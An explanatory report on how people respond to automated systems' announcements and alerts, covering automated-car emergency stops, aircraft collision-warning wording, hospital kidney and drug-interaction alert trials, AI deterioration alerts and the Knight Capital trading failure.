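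## Telling the human what is about to happen: cars and aircraft

Drivers who interrupt a correct automatic manoeuvre often do not know what the car is about to do. One possible remedy is an intent signal, a message that describes the system's next action in advance. It may prevent automation surprise, but it also gives the supervisor time to object, and in driving experiments many people did. Aircraft collision warnings pose a related problem, because they describe what the pilot should do and pilots have misunderstood the wording.

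### Announcing an emergency stop

In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) studied cars that stop themselves when they meet a situation they cannot drive through. The aim is a safe stop, a state worked out in advance in which the system can halt without causing new harm.

In the first simulator experiment, 56 people did a task on a handheld screen while the car drove at 80 km/h in the right-hand lane of a three-lane motorway. A broken-down vehicle blocked the lane 200 metres ahead, or nine seconds away. The car announced its plan with two beeps and a spoken message, and showed it on the dashboard. Each driver experienced two manoeuvres. In one, the car announced it would stop in its own lane. In the other, it announced it would swerve to the right, and then stopped on the hard shoulder, the emergency lane at the side. The announcement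 took about three seconds, and then the manoeuvre began.

The automation worked perfectly, so a driver who did nothing would have stopped safely. Even so, 36 of the 56 drivers (64 percent) intervened at least once, on average six seconds after the announcement began. Almost all steered left to pass the obstacle. Four clearly overcorrected, colliding with traffic coming up from behind in the middle lane. There were five other dangerous situations, including one in which the car crossed two lanes and ended up about 20 centimetres from the guardrail.

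The danger continued after the stop, when the car asked the driver to continue manually. Most drivers who had not intervened pulled out from a standstill into the middle lane instead of passing the obstacle on the hard shoulder. A full comparison of intervening and not intervening would therefore have to include both the stop and the restart.

Karakaya also tested whether limiting the driver's control would help. For half the drivers, the brake and accelerator did nothing during the manoeuvre. The steering wheel stayed connected, but it turned as the car steered itself, and the driver had to push hard against it to change direction.

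| Outcome | Pedals working | Pedals disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who intervened at least once | 20 of 28 | 16 of 28 |
| Interventions in total | 27 | 21 |
| Collisions | 1 | 3 |
| Other dangerous situations | 3 | 2 |

Five of the 21 interventions with disabled pedals led to a collision or another dangerous situation, compared with four of the 27 with working pedals. These numbers are too small to show that disabling the pedals made driving more dangerous, but there is no sign that it helped. It could also do harm, because a driver who can steer into the next lane but cannot brake or accelerate is unlikely to fit into a gap in the traffic. Karakaya concludes that a car that blocks the driver's input must block the steering as well as the pedals.

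### Adding advice to the announcement

The second experiment tested whether better information would lead to better decisions. Thirty-six drivers saw the car's planned path as blue arrows that appeared to lie on the road ahead, with brackets marking the obstacle. A voice also announced that the car would swerve right. The obstacle was 11 seconds away, and the car drove on for 6.5 seconds before it began to move onto the hard shoulder and stop.

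Each person drove once with this display and once with a version that added advice for anyone who wanted to take over. That version coloured the middle lane green if it was free. If the lane was occupied, the display marked it with a red line and coloured the hard shoulder green.

Drivers intervened in at least one of the two manoeuvres in 52 of the 71 usable drives, or 73 percent. The advice did not reduce this share. Drivers intervened in 28 of 36 drives with advice and 24 of 35 without it, and the difference was not statistically significant in either traffic situation.

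The advice did affect what drivers did after they took over, most clearly when a convoy of seven vehicles travelling at about 120 km/h occupied the middle lane. The convoy would have needed roughly 15 seconds to pass a car that kept going at 80 km/h, longer than the time left before the obstacle.

| Driver's action with the middle lane occupied | Planned path only | Planned path and advice |
|---|---|---|
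| Passed the obstacle on the left | 7 | 3 |
| Passed it on the right, over the hard shoulder | 2 | 4 |
| Stopped on the hard shoulder | 1 | 7 |
| Did not intervene | 25 | 22 |

Among those who intervened, the share who passed on the left fell from 70 to 21 percent. Half of those who had advice stopped on the hard shoulder, which the car was about to do anyway, so their interventions were unneeded but harmless.

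The evidence that the advice prevented harm is weaker. When the middle lane was occupied, three of 14 interventions went wrong with advice and three of 10 without it. With each display, one driver crashed and two went too far right while passing and ended up on the grass. When the lane was free, one of 25 interventions went wrong with advice and three of 22 without it. Interventions were somewhat less likely to go wrong with advice, but when the lane was occupied, the same number went wrong with and without it.

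The dashboard showed "DO NOT INTERVENE!" in red once the car began its manoeuvre, but most drivers had already intervened by then. The average driver intervened after about four seconds, and only one waited until the manoeuvre had started.

### Why drivers opposed the plan

According to Karakaya, drivers intervened because they wanted a different manoeuvre. Disagreement with the car's strategy made up 67 percent of the reasons people gave for intervening in the first experiment and 70 percent in the second. Lack of trust in the automation made up only 13 and 5 percent. In an earlier survey, 49 people watched videos of different manoeuvres, and they too preferred changing lanes to stopping behind an obstacle.

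Hu et al. (2025), who studied a similar display, instead attribute excessive takeovers to a lack of trust. Becker's experiments on sudden braking also linked low trust to intervention. The two explanations are compatible, because a driver who wants to pass on the left may still accept the car's plan if they trust it enough. In Karakaya's second experiment, trust in the automation was the most common reason for not intervening, at 49 percent. People also gave their reasons after the event, and they may find it easier to explain a snap decision as disagreement with the manoeuvre than as panic.

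Some of the drivers' objections were reasonable. In another of Karakaya's experiments, 35 people drove near an automated car that was avoiding an obstacle. They coped best when it stopped on the hard shoulder, less well when it swerved left to imitate a driver's intervention, and worst when it stopped in its own lane. So a driver who opposes a stop in the lane may be right about the danger to others. But people in the first experiment intervened almost as often against the hard-shoulder stop (23 times) as against the stop in the lane (25 times).

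If people intervene mainly because they disagree with the automated action, an intent signal may not prevent interventions and could even encourage them, because people learn sooner about something they will oppose. Drivers did intervene about two seconds sooner in the second experiment, in which they could see the planned path on the road. But that experiment also used a different simulator setup and gave drivers more time, so the display may not be the reason. The researchers had also asked each participant to intervene once during practice, which may have made intervening seem normal.

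Neither experiment can settle whether announcements increase or reduce interventions, because every driver heard one. That would require a group whose car carried out the same manoeuvre in silence. Three other studies offer indirect evidence:

- *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) found that sharing the car's awareness of its surroundings reduced the number of times drivers switched off the automation, without delaying their response when they had to take over. Drivers who know that the car has noticed a hazard may see less need to step in.
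- *Effects of Explanation Specificity on Passengers in Autonomous Driving* (2023) gave people in virtual reality vaguer or more specific explanations of a car's decisions. The specific ones made them feel safer but also strengthened the feeling that they should take over. They had no way to do so, and their feelings may not predict what they would have done.
- Karakaya cites a 2020 experiment by Feierle, Holderied and Bengler in simulated city traffic. Drivers had only 0.7 seconds in which to take over, the message was deliberately unobtrusive and the car then braked very hard. Nobody intervened, perhaps because nobody had time.

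Karakaya proposes a procedure that depends on whether the lane to the left is free. If it is free, the car should announce its plan, show that the lane is safe and give the driver five seconds to take over. If it is occupied, the car should block the pedals and steering where possible, and tell the driver not to intervene. The second rule would have prevented the crashes in the simulator, where the automation never failed. On a real road, it would also stop a driver from correcting a car that had misjudged the situation. None of Karakaya's experiments tested the complete procedure.

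### What the car is doing, and why

*Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014) also compared different kinds of message. In a simulator, 64 students drove a 12-kilometre course themselves, but the car braked automatically for sudden hazards such as debris or a pedestrian stepping into the road. One group heard nothing beforehand. The others heard what the car was doing ("Car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both ("Car is braking due to obstacle ahead").

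Drivers who heard only what the car was doing went over the edge of the road most often, 2.81 times on average. Those who heard both the action and the reason averaged 1.06 times, the fewest of the four groups. Hearing the reason made no difference for drivers who did not hear the action.

Koo and colleagues suggest that "Car is braking" makes drivers think the car is in charge, so they become passive and neglect the steering, which was still their job. The message may also leave them wondering what the hazard is. Either explanation could be right, but the experiment did not test them against each other.

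Drivers who heard both parts of the message drove most safely but reported the most negative feelings, on an index that combined anxiety, annoyance and frustration. Those who heard only the reason felt best. Koo and colleagues think the combined message contained too much to take in at once. They recommend it for critical situations and the reason alone for less urgent ones.

This evidence is limited. The researchers compared six measures of driving, including collisions, and only road-edge excursions differed significantly. If the message had no effect and the measures were independent, the chance of at least one result this strong would be about 6 percent. They also didn't measure whether drivers interfered with the automatic braking. The result shows that a message about one part of the driving can affect how people handle another part, which is a different problem from overcorrection.

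The messages in that experiment all came before the car braked. *Look who's talking now* (Du, Haspiel and colleagues, 2019) varied the timing. Thirty-two people each took four simulated rides in a car that did all the driving. On one ride, the car gave no explanations. On another, it explained each unexpected action seven seconds in advance, for example "Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down." On a third, the explanation came within a second after the action. On the fourth, the car explained each proposed action and then asked for permission.

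People rated their trust highest when the explanation came before the action. Explanations that came afterwards did not help, so explanations in general did not raise trust compared with silence. Anxiety and mental workload did not differ significantly between the four rides.

The car that asked for permission gave people more control, but they preferred the one that explained and then acted, and thought it was more intelligent. They also gave the car that asked for permission lower trust scores, but when they ranked the four rides by trust, they placed it about level with the one that explained in advance.

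The rides also differed in their events. For instance, the car that gave no explanation met a swerving vehicle, while the one that explained in advance did not. Some of the difference in trust may therefore come from the events rather than the timing of the explanations. The researchers had also told people not to take over, so the study cannot show whether earlier explanations lead to fewer interventions.

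Whether advance explanations reduce anxiety may depend on who is driving. Du and colleagues cite a 2016 experiment by Koo and others in which they did. Those drivers were at the controls when the car braked on its own, so an unexplained action conflicted with what they were doing, a conflict that passengers in a fully automated car don't face.

Late explanations can still be useful. In a 2018 experiment by Körber and colleagues, an explanation given after a request to take over did not increase trust, but people felt they understood the system better. *Timing Matters*, a paper on when cars should give explanations, cites the same experiment as evidence that an explanation 14 seconds after the request can improve a driver's awareness of the situation. By then, the driver has dealt with the emergency and can attend to the explanation.

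*Human-Centric explanations for users in automated Vehicles*, a review of 59 articles, concludes that explaining why the car acts works better than describing what it does, and recommends giving the explanation before the car acts. *When2Talk* (2026) adds that people's reactions also depend on how risky and difficult the drive seems, whether the explanation is correct, and their cultural background. A message may therefore work less well in heavy traffic than in a quiet simulator.

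### Rewording the collision warning in aircraft

Airliners carry a collision avoidance system called TCAS, which tracks nearby aircraft. If it calculates a risk of collision, it first alerts the pilots to the other aircraft. If the risk grows, it issues a resolution advisory, an instruction to climb, descend or limit the vertical speed. The pilots hear a short phrase and see the required vertical speed on a display, usually as a green zone to fly towards and a red zone to avoid. They have only seconds to move the controls in response.

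One of these phrases was "Adjust vertical speed, adjust". It always meant that the pilot should reduce the rate of climb or descent to 2,000, 1,000, 500 or 0 feet a minute. The direction and amount of the change appeared only on the display. According to the Flight Safety Foundation (2009), these advisories made up nearly two-thirds of all resolution advisories in European airspace. They occurred mainly when aircraft were about to level off 1,000 feet apart.

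SKYbrary's *TCAS II version 7.1* reports that monitoring in Europe from 2000 onwards found many cases in which pilots told to "Adjust vertical speed" increased it when the advisory required them to reduce it. SKYbrary's *Wrong reaction to “Adjust Vertical Speed” RA* (2022) notes that in some cases this brought the aircraft closer together. Pilots have also misinterpreted other phrases that did not spell out the action. SKYbrary's *Misinterpretation of TCAS RA Aural Annunciation Messages* lists "Monitor vertical speed" and "Maintain vertical speed, maintain" among them.

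The next version of the system replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that the pilot must now always reduce the vertical speed to zero promptly, without waiting for the next flight level. The new phrase names the result the pilot should achieve and replaces four possible targets with one. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, gives clarity as the reason for the change.

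Before the change, MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) tested the revised system in more than eight million simulated encounters based on recorded US flights, partly to find out whether levelling off would be safer than the old adjustments. Researchers can use such a simulation to compare the resulting flight paths, but they have to assume how pilots will respond to the words.

Some pilots then responded too strongly to the new phrase. *“Level off, level off” RA* (2014), in EUROCONTROL's ACAS II Bulletin, reports that climbing pilots sometimes began to descend and descending pilots sometimes began to climb, in some cases at significant rates. These pilots started in the right direction but went too far, whereas the old phrase had led to corrections in the wrong direction.

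A pilot who goes too far can create a new conflict. In one of the bulletin's examples, the aircraft is clear of the other traffic 40 seconds after the advisory. A pilot who spent those 40 seconds descending at 1,500 feet a minute would lose 1,000 feet, which is the whole vertical spacing between aircraft on neighbouring levels.

The original advisory may have been unnecessary. TCAS works from closing speed and vertical speed and has no information about air traffic control instructions, so it can issue an advisory when both crews are about to level off exactly as instructed. An overreaction could then turn a safe situation into a dangerous one. But a pilot cannot safely ignore the advisory, because the other crew may have made a mistake. The bulletin therefore also repeats international advice to climb or descend at no more than 1,500 feet a minute over the last 1,000 feet, which prevents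 many of these advisories.

It is unclear how much the new wording helped. The reports describe "many" wrong responses before the change and "some" excessive ones after it, but give no rates. When the bulletin appeared in August 2014, at most 20 percent of the aircraft that needed the new version had it, so there may have been fewer reports after the change because fewer aircraft were using the new wording. A fair comparison would need the number of advisories issued with each phrase and the share that pilots responded to correctly.

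Airbus went further and developed a mode, first used on the A380, in which the autopilot can fly the response. If the autopilot is off, the pilot follows the flight director. With the autopilot engaged, the pilots don't have to translate a phrase into a control movement, so neither of these misunderstandings can directly affect the manoeuvre. They still supervise it and can disconnect the autopilot, which puts them in much the same position as Karakaya's drivers, who had to decide whether to let an announced manoeuvre continue.

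### Which features of a message had measurable effects

The car experiments found effects of timing, content, reasons and advice, but they measured different things.

| Feature of the message | Effect on attitudes | Effect on behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation before the action instead of after it | More trust (Du and colleagues) | Not measured |
| Reason added to a description of the action | Greater acceptance of the system, but more negative feelings (Koo and colleagues) | Fewer road-edge excursions |
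| Advice added to the planned path | Lower workload, better understanding of the system (Karakaya) | Safer choice of manoeuvre, but no fewer interventions |

Only the advice was tested on people who could interrupt the manoeuvre. It probably helped because it addressed the alternative they had in mind. The planned path showed drivers where the car would go, but someone who wanted to pass on the left needed to know that the left lane was occupied. Karakaya's display included that fact and a recommendation to use the hard shoulder. Testing the two separately would show whether drivers need the recommendation or only the reason their own plan will not work.

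## Hospital alerts for kidney injury and drug interactions

Much hospital software only raises alerts, and a clinician decides what to do. The clinician overcorrects if an alert prompts them to give treatment that the patient would have been better off without. Clinicians can also follow an alert they should have overridden, or ignore one they should have followed.

A hospital can show an alert for some patients and withhold it for others at random, so the evidence about what would have happened without the alert can be unusually good.

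### The Yale trial of kidney alerts

Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function. About 15 percent of hospital patients develop it, but it causes no symptoms and clinicians often miss it. The usual sign is a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood.

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) reports a trial of a pop-up alert on 6,030 patients in six hospitals of the Yale New Haven system. When a patient's creatinine rose far enough, the software randomly assigned the patient to an alert or to usual care. In the alert group, the pop-up appeared whenever someone who could order treatment opened the patient's record. A clinician who clicked to agree or disagree with the diagnosis stopped seeing the alert for 48 hours. In the usual-care group, the software logged the alert but did not display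 it.

The pop-up offered to add kidney injury to the patient's list of problems and linked to a menu of low-risk tests. It recommended no treatment, and the researchers deliberately left intravenous fluids off the menu.

| Action or outcome | Alert | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Intravenous fluid drip ordered within 24 hours | 38.4% | 34.8% |
| Urine test within 24 hours | 17.0% | 14.9% |
| Creatinine measured again | 87.2% | 85.2% |
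| Kidney injury recorded during the stay | 70.0% | 63.0% |
| Kidney specialist consulted within 14 days | 23.8% | 23.9% |
| Worse kidney injury, dialysis or death within 14 days (main outcome) | 21.3% | 20.9% |
| Death within 14 days | 8.9% | 8.9% |

Clinicians noticed the alert and did slightly more, including giving fluids that the alert had not mentioned. Patients did no better or worse on average.

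### Deaths in the two non-teaching hospitals

Results differed greatly between hospitals, which the average did not show. In the two non-teaching hospitals, 59 of 379 patients in the alert group died (15.6 percent), compared with 33 of 386 under usual care (8.6 percent). At the usual-care rate, about 32 patients in the alert group would have died, about 27 fewer than the actual number.

The four teaching hospitals had the opposite pattern. Subtracting the non-teaching hospitals' figures from the totals leaves 213 deaths among 2,680 patients with alerts (7.9 percent) and 232 among 2,585 without (9.0 percent). That is about 28 fewer deaths than the usual-care rate would have produced, which almost exactly offsets the excess in the non-teaching hospitals. This apparent benefit could easily be due to chance, but the apparent harm in the non-teaching hospitals is harder to dismiss, since a difference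 at least that large would arise about three times in a thousand if the alert had no effect (P = 0.003).

However, Wilson and colleagues chose to compare teaching with non-teaching hospitals after seeing the results, so the P value of 0.001 for the difference in the alert's effect on deaths overstates the evidence. There are 31 ways to divide six hospitals into two groups, and some will show a contrast by chance. Multiplying the P value by 31, a deliberately strict correction, gives about 0.03. A test the researchers had planned in advance, of whether the effect varied across the six hospitals, gave a borderline P value of 0.05.

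Adjusting for differences in the patients' health at the start reduced the relative risk of death in the non-teaching hospitals from 1.82 to 1.58, so part of the excess probably reflects sicker patients in the alert group. But two years before the trial, the death rate among similar patients in these hospitals was 8.6 percent, the same as in the comparison group, so the gap came from an unusually high death rate in the alert group.

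Wilson and colleagues conclude that the alerts may have caused harm in some settings, but they call this a hypothesis and consider it premature to blame the hospitals' non-teaching status. An independent board reviewed the data four times during the trial, but its analyses did not separate the hospitals, so it could not have seen the pattern. The researchers had obtained permission to enrol patients without consent because everyone involved assumed that an alert carried minimal risk.

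### Did clinicians overtreat?

The most natural explanation based on overcorrection is that patients received too much fluid. Fluids help a patient whose kidneys are short of blood flow, but they can overload the heart and lungs of a patient who already has too much fluid. A clinician who sees "kidney injury" and orders a drip out of habit could therefore do harm.

Across the whole trial, the alert raised the share of patients with a fluid order by about 4 percentage points, while the death rate in the non-teaching hospitals rose by 7 percentage points. If fluid orders rose by a similar amount in those hospitals, the increase could explain only about half of the extra deaths, even if every additional patient given fluids had died as a result.

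The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which checks whether an effect shrinks after accounting for a possible step between cause and outcome. Wilson (2025), in *A Trial of a “Kidney Action Team” for Hospitalized Patients*, a set of lecture slides, lists 15 such steps, including fluids, oxygen levels, breathing rate, drugs and the number of other alerts. The adjusted relative risk stayed between 1.51 and 1.61 whichever one they included, and none explained more than 3 percent of the effect. This is evidence against any single common mistake, but it does not rule out several rarer ones, such as giving fluids to a few patients with heart failure and missing an infection in others, because each one's small effect would be hard to detect among 92 deaths.

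Wilson raised excess fluid and distraction as possible explanations in Medical Xpress' *Early-warning alerts for acute kidney injury fail to reduce patient risks* (2021), but added, "We don't have one clear culprit". Distraction would not be overcorrection, because a doctor who overlooks a worsening infection while spending time on a mild kidney problem has treated the kidneys correctly and neglected something else. The trial paper also suggests that alerts may push clinicians to act unnecessarily, perhaps because they fear a lawsuit if they do nothing. That would be overcorrection, but the trial did not record why clinicians acted.

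The earlier evidence adds little support. In a single-hospital trial that Wilson and colleagues published in *The Lancet* in 2015, 7.7 percent of patients with alerts died within 14 days, compared with 7.1 percent of those without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, the alert paged a clinician and a pharmacist and linked to treatment guidelines, but did not change how clinicians managed the injury. It is therefore unlikely to have caused deaths through overtreatment of the kidneys, though it could still have distracted staff.

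The 2024 meta-analysis *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury* pooled results from many alert systems and found no clear effect on deaths. It linked alerts to more dialysis, which may mean that clinicians overtreated patients or that they recognised patients who needed it. At most, the trials support the conclusion that kidney alerts don't save lives on average and may have caused some deaths in two hospitals, for reasons nobody has identified.

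### Alerts that recommend an action

A clinician who sees a "kidney injury" alert learns what is wrong but not what to do. A more specific alert might work better, and the collision warning in aircraft was reworded for the same reason.

Wilson and other colleagues tested this in a second trial at Yale, published in 2023. It covered 5,060 patients with kidney injury who were taking at least one of three kinds of drug that can affect the kidneys: anti-inflammatory painkillers, certain blood pressure drugs, and proton pump inhibitors, which reduce stomach acid. The alert named the drug and linked to the page where the clinician could stop it.

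Clinicians stopped at least one of these drugs within 24 hours for 61.1 percent of patients with alerts and 55.9 percent of those without. The main outcome, again worse kidney injury, dialysis or death, occurred in 23.1 percent of patients with alerts and 25.3 percent of those without, a difference that chance could explain. Wilson also reports no significant increase in the side effects the researchers looked for, such as worse pain or high blood pressure.

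Patients taking acid reducers did seem to benefit, with the main outcome in 27 percent of those with alerts and 31 percent of those without. But the alert raised the share who stopped the drug only from 17 to 22 percent. Stopping the drug could explain the whole benefit only if it spared about four of every five of these extra patients a bad outcome. The researchers estimated that it accounted for about a tenth of the effect. The benefit is open to the same doubt as the deaths in the first trial, because it appeared in part of the sample and the change in treatment looks too small to have produced it.

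Advice tailored to each patient did not improve outcomes either. In a later trial of 4,003 patients at seven hospitals, a physician and a pharmacist reviewed each new case remotely and wrote recommendations, typically within an hour of the injury appearing. Software then randomly selected which patients' clinicians would see them. Because the team wrote recommendations for every patient, the researchers could count how many recommendations clinicians carried out without seeing them.

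| Result | Recommendations shown | Recommendations withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations carried out within 24 hours | 33.8% | 24.3% |
| Kidney injury worsened within 14 days | 13.5% | 13.0% |
| Dialysis within 14 days | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Death within 14 days | 9.6% | 9.2% |

Of the 188 clinicians who answered a survey, 78 percent called the recommendations helpful. But their patients did no better, so clinicians' approval is a poor guide to whether an alert works.

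A Chinese hospital combined an alert with a bundle of standard care measures. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) found in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* that more patients received several of the measures and many more received a diagnosis, but neither kidney function nor other outcomes improved. The researchers acknowledged that the bundle may have been too weak, according to the medical news site HCPLive.

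Specific alerts change care more reliably than general ones, but none of these trials showed an overall benefit to patients. Wilson explains this with four conditions for a useful alert: the clinician doesn't already know about the problem, the clinician cares about it, there is a specific action to take, and that action makes a difference. An alert that names a drug or a test meets the third condition. The fourth depends on what treatments exist, and no drug reliably reverses acute kidney injury.

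Alerts might still help some patients and harm others. Yale University's *Learning Alerts for Acute Kidney Injury*, a registry entry for a completed trial of 2,046 patients, describes a direct test. A statistical model predicted which patients would benefit from an alert. In one group, only those patients triggered alerts, and in the other, only patients predicted not to benefit did. A difference between the groups would show that the model can distinguish the two kinds of patient. The entry gives no results, and all four hospitals in the trial were teaching hospitals, so it cannot settle what happened in the two non-teaching hospitals.

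### An alert that almost blocked a prescription

Warfarin prevents blood clots. The antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole strengthens its effect and can cause dangerous bleeding, so doctors usually avoid giving the two together. AHRQ PSNet's *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert* (2016) notes that clinicians ignore many warnings about such pairs. Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania therefore tested a warning that was much harder to ignore. It essentially prevented a clinician from ordering one drug for a patient already receiving the other.

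The trial, published in 2010, randomly assigned 1,981 clinicians to the new near-block alert or to the hospital's standard practice, in which a pharmacist warned them about the combination. The researchers counted a response as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. That happened after 111 of 194 alerts (57.2 percent) in the near-block group and 20 of 148 (13.5 percent) in the comparison group.

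After six months, the university's review board stopped the trial because four patients had received necessary treatment late. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin, with delays of up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reported that none of the four came to harm, while HealthExec's *AIM Feature* called the delays clinically important. Both can be true, because a delay can be dangerous without harming the patient.

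The near-block produced 111 desired responses, compared with about 26 expected at the comparison group's rate. It therefore stopped about 85 additional orders, but it also delayed treatment for four patients, or roughly one delay for every 21 additional orders stopped. Whether the benefit justified the delays depends on how much bleeding those orders would have caused, which the trial was not designed to measure. The measure of success was also flawed because it counted clinicians as responding correctly even when they gave up on a drug the patient urgently needed.

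These clinicians did not overcorrect. The machine interrupted their order and they let the interruption stand when they should have overridden it or found another way to treat the patient promptly. The harm came from compliance, and a simple calculation shows how compliance can rise while patients fare worse. Let q be the share of alerts that are wrong for the patient, B the benefit of following a correct alert and H the harm of following a wrong one. If clinicians follow a fraction f of the correct alerts and a fraction g of the wrong ones, the average benefit per alert is

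(1 − q)·f·B − q·g·H

Suppose that 20 of every 100 alerts are wrong, and that following a wrong alert does three times as much harm as following a correct one does good. With a mild alert, clinicians follow half of the correct alerts and a tenth of the wrong ones, for a net benefit of 40 − 6 = 34 units. With a near-block, they follow 90 percent of both, and the net benefit is 72 − 54 = 18 units. Compliance more than doubles, from 42 to 90 alerts in 100, but the benefit falls by almost half because the stronger alert also discourages clinicians from using their judgement about exceptions.

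If clinicians cannot recognise the exceptions at all, f and g are equal, and a stronger alert magnifies whatever effect the mild one had. Strengthening the alert then helps only if q is below B/(B + H), which is 25 percent in this example.

Harm of this kind has been reported outside that trial too. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a review of 69 studies, mentions an alert meant to shorten the use of preventive antibiotics in heart surgery. Surgical wound infections rose after the hospital introduced it. The review cites no randomised comparison for that rise, so something other than the alert may have caused it.

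### Overridden alerts

Clinicians dismiss most drug alerts, which is the opposite problem. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) studied almost 25,000 drug-interaction alerts in primary care practices near Boston. Clinicians overrode about 60 percent, even though the practices had already screened out many unimportant warnings. Slight and colleagues reviewed 496 overrides by the clinicians who overrode alerts most often and judged 68 percent appropriate.

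If that share held for all the overrides, clinicians would have accepted 40 of every 100 alerts, rightly overridden 41 and wrongly overridden 19. Making every alert harder to override could prevent some of the 19 mistakes, but it could also obstruct the 41 good decisions. The real share of good overrides could be higher or lower, because clinicians who override less often may choose more carefully or see different patients.

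Frequent unhelpful alerts also make people less attentive to the useful ones, which clinicians call alert fatigue. Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues (2015), in *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides*, warn that too many alerts can lead doctors to override important ones. Their hospital in Japan required a password to override the more serious warnings. A password slows a reflexive click but still lets a doctor with a good reason proceed, so it is stricter than an ordinary pop-up and less strict than Strom's near-block.

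Alert fatigue and overcorrection call for different remedies, though fewer and more accurate alerts should reduce both. Louder or stricter alerts reduce the effects of fatigue at first, but they make clinicians more likely to follow a wrong alert, and each one interrupts other work.

It is unclear whether drug-interaction alerts help patients. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed the research and found no significant improvement in outcomes that matter to patients. In the review of 69 studies, most of those that measured patient outcomes reported a benefit, but that review covers many kinds of alert, including warnings about doses and laboratory results. An alert that a dose is too high for a patient's kidneys gives the clinician a specific correction to make, whereas many interaction alerts only warn of a possible risk, which the clinician may have already weighed.

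### AI-based alerts for patients in danger

Newer alerts use machine learning to predict which patients will deteriorate, and several studies have reported fewer deaths. The largest recent study covers 23,132 patients in 11 RWJBarnabas Health hospitals in New Jersey. The software calculates a risk score from the patient's record and sends alerts directly to the phones of the hospital's rapid response team, which treats patients in sudden danger. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the death rate among high-risk patients fell from 23.1 to 18.6 percent after the hospitals introduced the software.

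*Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes an association because it is a before-and-after comparison. The raw figures imply a 24 percent fall in the odds of death, but the fall was 18 percent after the researchers adjusted for risk, so some of the improvement came from a change in the patients. Other changes over time could account for more of it. Wilson and colleagues cite a before-and-after study of kidney alerts in 64,512 patients, in which deaths fell from 10.2 to 9.4 percent, but their own randomised trial did not reproduce this benefit.

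*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest*, a non-randomised trial from January 2026, also found fewer cardiac arrests and deaths on general wards that acted on AI alerts. Patients did worse where staff responded late or followed fewer alerts. Following the alerts may have saved lives, but an overstretched ward would both respond slowly and have worse results for other reasons.

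*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (2024) provides stronger, randomised evidence. Software read the heart tracings of 15,965 hospital patients and, in the alert group, warned doctors about those at high risk of dying. Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent of the others, or about one fewer death for every 140 patients.

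The link between alerts and patient benefit is clearer for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised project with 598 emergency patients in which software flagged possible sepsis and notified a pharmacist. The median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 to 2.3 hours, and the median time patients spent alive and out of hospital over the next 28 days rose from 22.5 to 24.1 days. In a Thai trial, a machine-learning alert raised the share of sepsis patients given antibiotics within an hour from 60.1 to 68.4 percent.

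These alerts probably do better than kidney alerts because they meet Wilson's fourth condition. Early antibiotics help in sepsis, and a rapid response team can immediately help a patient whose breathing is failing. The Yale doctors would not have had a better treatment for damaged kidneys even if the predictions had been more accurate.

Both sepsis trials, however, analysed only patients who had sepsis, so their results leave out people whom the software flagged wrongly and who may have received unnecessary antibiotics. Overcorrection would occur mainly among those people. The heart-tracing trial compared deaths among all patients, flagged or not, so its result includes any deaths caused by false alarms.

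## Knight Capital: a software repair that spread the fault

Engineers at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, had to work out what was wrong with the software itself, whereas clinicians in the hospital cases had to judge whether the software was right about a patient. On 1 August 2012, Knight's automated trading system sent unwanted orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. One attempt to repair it spread the fault to more machines. The firm lost more than $460 million.

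The most detailed public account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the case against the firm by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

### How the old code came back into use

Knight's order router, SMARS, ran on eight servers. It split customers' orders, called parent orders, into smaller child orders and sent these to exchanges. The servers still held the code for Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded and stopped sending child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved this counting to an earlier point in the router's code. After the change, Power Peg would keep sending child orders even when the parent order was complete, but Knight did not retest it.

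In July 2012, Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. Its engineers wrote new code to replace Power Peg and reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July they installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked, so an order's treatment now depended on which server received it.

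| Code on the server | Order without the flag | Order with the flag |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Power Peg stays inactive | Power Peg sends child orders without stopping |
| New | Normal handling | Correct handling under the new programme |

When the market opened at 9:30, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares Knight had already traded. Another part of Knight's system had registered that the parent orders were complete, but that information did not reach the router.

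Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the system was still trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. Flagged orders arriving at those servers then also activated Power Peg there. The SEC writes that this step "worsened the problem".

Power Peg processed 212 parent orders and produced over 4 million trades, or about 19,000 per order, covering more than 397 million shares in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of shares in the other 74. The SEC's press release (2013) describes the 4 million as orders sent, but the settlement order counts them as completed trades.

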